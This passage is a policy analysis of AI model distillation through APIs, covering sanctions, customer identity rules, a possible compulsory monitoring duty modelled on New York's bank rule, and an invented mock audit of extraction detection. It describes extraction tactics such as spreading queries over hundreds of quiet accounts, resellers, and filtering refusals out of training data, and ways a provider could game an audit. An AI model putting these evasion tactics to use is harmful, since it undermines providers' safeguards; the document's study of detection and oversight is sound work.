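Financial sanctions could change providers' behaviour more than extractors'. Under American sanctions law, a company can face a civil penalty for dealing with a blocked business even if it didn't know who the customer was. If the Treasury blocked Alibaba, an American provider would have a strong legal reason to look for accounts that secretly belonged to it, even without a monitoring rule. Just Security warns that sanctions and Entity List designations would create considerable screening work for cloud companies, API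 intermediaries and model platforms. It recommends transition periods and general licences to limit the disruption, including for American firms that have built products on Chinese open models.

### Rules on knowing the customer

American law requires banks to verify who their customers are but has no equivalent general rule for AI APIs. OpenAI and Anthropic use identity checks under their own policies.

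In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for cloud computing. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. The companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and network addresses, many of which also help link accounts. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule.

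That proposal would have covered few API customers in any case, because it defined the regulated service as computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. A customer would have faced an identity check for renting a server to train a student model, but not for sending a million prompts to the teacher model.

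## Whether monitoring should be compulsory, and how a duty could be tested

A monitoring duty would legally require providers to look for extraction in their API traffic. The largest AI companies already do this by choice, so the argument is mainly about whether smaller developers, cloud platforms and aggregators would monitor without a law, and whether the public has enough at stake to justify requiring it.

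### What the proposals ask for

None of the main American policy proposals on distillation would make monitoring compulsory. IAPS came closest in March 2026, when it suggested that NIST explore a framework of "minimum defensive standards" for access controls, detection and monitoring, prevention and response. IAPS expected smaller providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to benefit most, because they lack the expertise to defend themselves and their weaknesses put others at risk. But NIST can't force private companies to follow its standards, so they would be binding only if Congress or a regulator required them or a contract included them. IAPS did not propose this in its later amendments to H.R. 8283.

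Other writers prefer guidance, information sharing and penalties. CNAS wants the government to clarify the law on information sharing and to impose sanctions, first on resellers and then on Chinese developers. It also wants an industry forum for exchanging warning signs. Just Security recommends a similar mix. Maldonado wants NIST to develop detection standards, and Toner wants the government to help companies monitor for misuse of all kinds. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that the government should write standards with industry and assist companies that ask for help. Hansen argues for "distillation regulation", but she means H.R. 8283 and sanctions.

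Sources disagree more about how well penalties would work. IAPS argues that detection without credible enforcement is unlikely to change extractors' incentives. The Center for Data Innovation warns that state-backed efforts may treat sanctions as a cost of doing business. Some resellers already treat bans that way. The Chinese reseller CloseAI, for example, includes a "ban cost" among its operating expenses, according to CNAS. If extractors treat penalties as a business expense, monitoring might make extraction more expensive without stopping it.

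### Who has a reason to look

An extractor is often a paying customer, so a provider that catches one may lose a sale. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away. Defences also use computing power and staff time, and they lose the goodwill of customers who are wrongly flagged. A company under pressure to grow could decide to put little effort into detection.

CNAS thinks the leading developers have strong reasons to monitor for extraction even without a legal duty, because helping a competitor costs them more than the extra API sales bring in. The behaviour of Anthropic and OpenAI supports this, since both built defences and banned large numbers of accounts when no law required it.

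Cloud platforms have less at stake because they don't depend on any one model staying ahead, and CNAS points out that the big American platforms also sell access to models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Commercial aggregators earn more by handling more requests, but they need continued access to American models, so a developer could make monitoring a condition of that access without a new law. A small developer would have much less bargaining power over Amazon.

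Banks face a similar difference in incentives. They work hard to detect card fraud because they often bear the loss. Money launderers can be profitable customers, so governments require banks to look for them. Extraction through a developer's own API is more like card fraud, while extraction through a cloud platform is more like laundering, because the platform earns a fee and someone else bears most of the harm. The incentive argument is therefore much stronger for a duty on platforms and aggregators than for one on the leading developers.

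### Campaigns that move to the weakest provider

The NSA, CISA and FBI report that campaigns switch routes when a provider blocks them. One provider's weak defences can therefore undo another's work, especially when both offer the same model.

When several platforms offer the same model, a minimum standard for the weakest platform can do far more good than better detection at the others. Suppose a campaign that collects 100,000 answers a day uses three platforms in turn, moving on each time it is caught. The first two catch it after one day each and the third takes 30 days, so it collects 3.2 million answers. If the first two caught it twice as fast, it would still collect 3.1 million. If the third instead caught it in one day, the total would fall to 300,000.

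Voluntary cooperation could achieve some of this, but it has been slow. Anthropic shares technical indicators, so Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* overstates the problem when it says American companies "are not collaborating with each other" to stop extraction. But lawyers' caution about antitrust law has limited this sharing, and a monitoring duty wouldn't remove that obstacle.

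An extractor could also avoid a national duty by moving to a foreign host that offers the same model, or to a foreign developer with a slightly weaker one. Developers can control the first risk by choosing who may host their models. The second risk matters less while the best models remain American, since distillers want the strongest teacher model they can access.

### Harm to people outside the contract

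The public-interest case for compulsory monitoring depends on extraction harming others besides the company that sells the model, because there is little reason to make a company protect only itself. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. This is plausible because distillers filter refusals out of their training data, so the student model may learn the teacher's skills without learning when the teacher declines to use them.

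Just Security describes a separate national-security interest in keeping these abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. On this view, the government has a reason to act even if an AI company is willing to accept its own losses.

The harm from distillation depends on how much it improves the student model. Developers can release dangerous models without distilling anything, and those that distil Claude can still train their own safeguards. Toner thinks it is unclear how significant distillation is and how feasible it is to defend against. IAPS also acknowledges that training on a teacher model's outputs doesn't always improve the student, but recommends acting as a precaution. Precaution makes more sense for a model that can help with serious cyberattacks than for one that writes product descriptions. This supports a duty limited to models with dangerous abilities rather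 than one that covers every API.

People whose personal details a model has memorised are also not parties to the contract. They can't protect themselves, and a provider has less commercial reason to guard their phone numbers than to guard its model's coding ability. But a single ordinary-looking query can reveal a phone number, so a duty to remove such data and test for leaks would help these people more than a duty to watch for large numbers of queries.

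### What a duty would cost

A fixed compliance cost weighs most on small companies. If a programme cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.02% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 20% at one that earns $10 million. CNAS names World Labs and Chai Discovery as specialised developers that distillers may target and that lack adequate defences. It recommends giving such companies public guidance. Shared tools and lighter duties for small firms could also help.

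Researchers would instead risk having legitimate work blocked. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. A provider that feared a fine for missing extraction might block similar work that it couldn't quickly distinguish from extraction. Banks have responded similarly to money-laundering rules, by closing the accounts of whole categories of customer they consider risky, such as money-transfer firms.

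Monitoring would also mean more surveillance of prompts, including those of people who have done nothing suspicious. In the United States, a legal duty to monitor could raise a constitutional problem. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but expressly does not require them to search for it. One reason is the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. If a law forced a company to search its users' files, a court might treat the company as acting for the government. A duty to read prompts could face the same objection. A duty based on payment and timing records would probably be less open to it, because the Supreme Court has given bank customers' account records little Fourth Amendment protection.

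Some critics question whether distillation is wrong at all. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if nobody owns copyright in an AI's outputs. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that a trade-secret claim over the reported campaigns is very unlikely to succeed under current American law. Johnson notes that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from artists and media organisations who say the companies trained on their work without permission or payment.

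These criticisms matter for a monitoring duty because the terms of service forbid training competing models. If the law required every provider to detect breaches of that ban, the government would be helping today's leading companies keep competitors out. A reader commenting on Interconnects warned that confusing ordinary distillation with API abuse could lead to "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The commenter was also promoting a product for securing APIs, but the concern is reasonable. A duty that covered only fraud and deliberate concealment would avoid much of the problem.

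Fixed rules would also become outdated quickly. Extractors once mainly collected answers and reasoning traces, but CNAS says they have since added data cleaning and grading. A law written around reasoning traces would already miss some of this. IAPS proposes that NIST update its framework regularly and publish interim guidance. Extractors could also learn from detailed public rules what to avoid, so CNAS wants official guidance to leave out specific detection methods.

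Together, these arguments give some support to a narrow monitoring duty for platforms and aggregators that offer models with dangerous abilities, provided that the duty protects researchers and limits how prompts are used. They don't justify a general duty on every company with an API.

### New York's rule for banks

New York already has a monitoring duty that raises many of the same problems. The regulation, 23 NYCRR 504, took effect in 2017 and covers state-chartered banks, state-licensed branches of foreign banks, cheque cashers and money transmitters. Federal law already required most of these businesses, though not cheque cashers, to report suspicious transactions, and New York added rules about how their monitoring must work.

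The regulation requires a bank to have a monitoring programme "reasonably designed" to find possible money laundering, based on an assessment of its own risks, but sets no detection rate. The bank must write down its detection scenarios, the assumptions behind them and its thresholds, and explain how staff investigate alerts and decide which to report. A second part of the regulation covers screening for transactions that American sanctions forbid.

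Banks must test the programme from end to end, before and after they introduce it. This includes checking that the right data enter the system, that the detection rules work as intended and that the outputs make sense. A bank that discovers a serious weakness must document its plan to fix it. End-to-end testing would transfer well to AI, because a provider with an excellent classifier could still miss a campaign if a cloud platform's traffic never reached the classifier.

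By 15 April each year, the board must adopt a resolution or a senior officer must sign a finding stating that the bank complies. The bank keeps the supporting records for five years so that the state's examiners can inspect them. An earlier draft included criminal penalties for officers who made incorrect certifications, and it barred banks from weakening their monitoring on the grounds that they lacked staff to review the alerts. The final version dropped both provisions.

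The regulator has punished companies whose compliance programmes worked poorly in practice. In 2022 it fined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million for failings that included certifying compliance when its monitoring fell short. In 2023 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which had a backlog of more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance.

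Most alerts in banking do not result in a report to the authorities. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions that reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that tracked law enforcement's response, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry.

Neither figure measures false alarms exactly, because several alerts can contribute to one report and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. The banks also had an interest in showing that the rules were wasteful. Even so, the figures are some evidence that a company may report too much when it risks a penalty for missing a suspicious customer but faces little consequence for flagging an innocent one. The same incentives could lead an AI provider to send the government thousands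 of weak reports.

Banks generally can't tell a customer that they have filed a report about them, because a launderer could use the warning to hide evidence. An AI rule shouldn't require the same secrecy when a provider suspends an account. A customer whose product has stopped working needs to know that the provider suspected extraction, even if the provider withholds the details of its detector.

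### Choices in drafting a duty

A duty to monitor works best when it falls on the company that can see the relevant traffic. CNAS divides the evidence into prompts, identities, network origins and behaviour over time. A developer sees all four on its own API but may see almost none when a customer uses its model through a cloud platform, so the platform should monitor the requests it handles. A rule could cover any company that sells access to a model above a set level of dangerous ability, with simpler duties for small companies. A threshold based on revenue alone would exempt a small company hosting a leading model, which an extraction campaign might then use. The duty need not cover models that anyone can download, because extractors don't have to query them through an API.

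The definition of extraction is as important as the list of companies. CNAS includes breaches of contractual controls, but only at scale, so minor violations don't count. Maldonado's test is narrower, requiring both account fraud and systematic extraction. It fits a monitoring duty better because providers can look for linked false accounts but usually can't see what a customer does with the answers. Providers could still enforce their own terms against an openly declared competitor, but the government wouldn't require them to.

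A process rule specifies what kind of programme a provider must run, as New York's does. An outcome rule would set a result the provider must achieve, such as catching 90% of campaigns. Nobody knows how many real campaigns a provider misses, so an inspector can't calculate that rate from ordinary traffic. But under a process rule alone, a provider can comply on paper without detecting campaigns well. A sensible compromise would require a written programme and regular tests with simulated campaigns, with the results published but no pass mark at first.

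An inspector checking a programme needs records of which detector was running, what threshold it used, which alerts it raised and what staff decided. A provider could keep these records for five years, as New York's banks do, without keeping every prompt that long. It should also record the evidence for each customer's suspension and the result of any appeal.

**Platforms and resellers.** Amazon promises not to share customers' prompts with model developers. A monitoring rule could respect that promise by having Amazon run the tests itself and send the developer only scores or codes. For legitimate resellers, the rule could follow the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, which would have extended its identity checks to them. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, would extend disclosure of vendors and owners down the whole chain, because lists of named companies go out of date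 as businesses restructure.

Illegal resellers won't follow such rules. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes sellers in Beijing who advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. The duty would have to fall on the provider that receives those requests, which could look for accounts that carry many people's traffic. CNAS adds that anyone can run open-source routing software on their own computers, so a rule aimed at the software would achieve little.

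Another possibility is to check the customers who rent computers to train the student model. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that companies selling the computing power needed to develop advanced AI verify their customers' identities, as banks do. This could catch a distiller that trains on rented American machines, but not one that uses its own. Lawfare warned that extending such checks to cloud computing could raise concerns about privacy, other countries' dependence on American companies and the reach of American law.

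Maldonado recommends legal protection for research, open-source development and security testing. A monitoring rule could apply this by stating that a provider doesn't breach its duty when it allows a documented research project to continue. The rule could also forbid suspensions based on volume alone and require a person to answer appeals within, say, two working days. Researchers shouldn't need the provider's permission in every case, because some of them are testing the provider's own claims.

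**Privacy.** A rule should let providers use monitoring data only to detect abuse, and require a court order or other legal process before the government can see the text of prompts. Sharing data between companies may also be limited by the Stored Communications Act, which restricts when American providers may disclose customers' messages and records. The Act has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but CNAS says it is unsettled whether this covers industry-wide sharing.

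CNAS suggests that companies share hashes of suspicious prompts, as a forum of technology companies already does with terrorist material. Changing one character normally produces a completely different hash, so hashes of whole prompts would miss most variations on a template. Hashes of short passages would catch more variations but would also match more prompts from innocent customers.

A provider should report confirmed campaigns above a certain size rather than every alert, which could create the same excess of paperwork as bank reporting. Yearly figures would also be useful, including how many customers the provider wrongly suspended and how long campaigns ran before it noticed them. Toner, writing about AI transparency in general, suggests that independent auditors could examine sensitive information at a company's own facilities under a confidentiality agreement. This arrangement would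 suit detection thresholds, which a regulator may need to check but shouldn't publish.

Toner also warns that measures aimed only at distillation could take staff away from more important work, such as detecting Chinese use of AI for cyberattacks. A duty to monitor for serious misuse, including extraction, would let a provider use the same records and reviewers to detect extraction and other misuse.

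### An illustrative audit

CNAS proposes that an industry forum should commission authorised attacks on its members' platforms to find weaknesses. A regulator could commission similar attacks to measure how well developers detect extraction. The numbers in the following audit are invented.

The provider authorises an independent auditor to run 20 mock campaigns during the year, four of each of five kinds, without telling the detection team when they will happen. Each campaign collects 20,000 answers a day. The auditor deletes the answers afterwards and never trains a model on them. A campaign counts as caught once the provider has restricted accounts that together send at least 80% of the campaign's requests. Without this rule, the provider could claim success after finding one account out of hundreds.

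| Kind of mock campaign | Caught | Time to detection | Answers collected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to obtain hidden reasoning | 4 of 4 | 10 minutes | About 140 |
| A few busy accounts | 4 of 4 | 3 hours | 2,500 |
| Grading and cleaning data | 4 of 4 | 2 days | 40,000 |
| Extraction mixed with ordinary work | 4 of 4 | 4 days | 80,000 |
| Hundreds of quiet accounts | 2 of 4 | 9 days | 180,000 |

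The provider caught 18 of the 20 campaigns, or 90%. With so few campaigns, luck could have changed the result considerably. One standard way to express this is the Wilson interval:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate of 0.9, *n* is 20, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the provider's true detection rate for such campaigns could plausibly be anywhere in that range. If the auditor ran 200 campaigns and the provider caught 180, the interval would narrow to about 85–93%.

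The formula also assumes that the campaigns are independent. Twenty copies of the same campaign would reveal little more than one, so the auditor needs to vary them. But varying them leaves few campaigns of each kind, which makes the intervals wide. For the quiet accounts, where the provider caught two of four, the interval is 15–85%.

A pass mark of 18 would produce some wrong decisions:

| True detection rate | Chance of catching at least 18 of 20 |
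|---|---|
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 92% |

A provider that exactly meets a 90% standard would fail the test about one time in three, while one that catches only 80% would pass about one time in five. If the weaker provider could take the test three times and submit its best result, its chance of passing would rise to 50%. The auditor should therefore report every attempt.

Six of the 18 campaigns the provider caught had already passed the roughly 59,000 answers collected for *s1* before they were stopped. If the score counted only campaigns stopped before that point, it would fall from 90% to 60%, with an interval of about 39–78%. The auditor should also include missed campaigns when reporting detection times, since an average for caught campaigns alone would make the provider look faster than it is.

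The auditor also needs innocent accounts, because a provider could catch all 20 campaigns by suspending every heavy user. Suppose the auditor sets up 300 accounts that do the work of evaluators, classrooms, retailers, safety testers and software teams, and the provider wrongly restricts six of them. That is a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9–4.3%. At a 2% rate, a service with 10,000 similar customers would wrongly restrict 200 of them.

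If the provider restricted none of the 300 innocent accounts, the true rate at which it wrongly restricts innocent customers could still be as high as about 1%. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 innocent accounts and no mistakes. Reviewing a random sample of the real customers whom the provider restricted would also help, because simulated customers may be more predictable.

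### Passing the test without being secure

If the auditor's mock accounts all opened in the same month or paid through the same company, a provider could learn to recognise them without getting any better at finding real campaigns. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and reduce pollution only while it lasted. The auditor could lower this risk by spreading its tests through the year and changing how it sets up accounts. Some of the provider's staff must know about the tests to authorise them, but they need to avoid telling the detection team.

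The provider could also prepare honestly but too narrowly, by tuning a detector for each of the five kinds of campaign once it knows them and neglecting everything else. It could hire extra reviewers for the audit year, or lower its thresholds and accept more false alarms until the auditor leaves. The auditor should keep some campaign types secret, introduce new ones each year and check that the settings used in the test match those in the provider's records.

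An audit could also mislead if it tested only the direct API. A provider could score well there while the same model remained almost unmonitored on a cloud platform or through an aggregator. The audit should cover every route customers can use to reach the model, and a good average shouldn't hide a route where the provider caught nothing.

A mock campaign can't measure whether a provider would notice extraction through purchased transcripts, because the buyer sends the provider no queries. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but sees the purchase of other people's conversations as a harder problem. If a director has to certify compliance each year, as in New York, the certificate should state which routes and kinds of campaign the auditor tested, and shouldn't declare the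 model safe from extraction.
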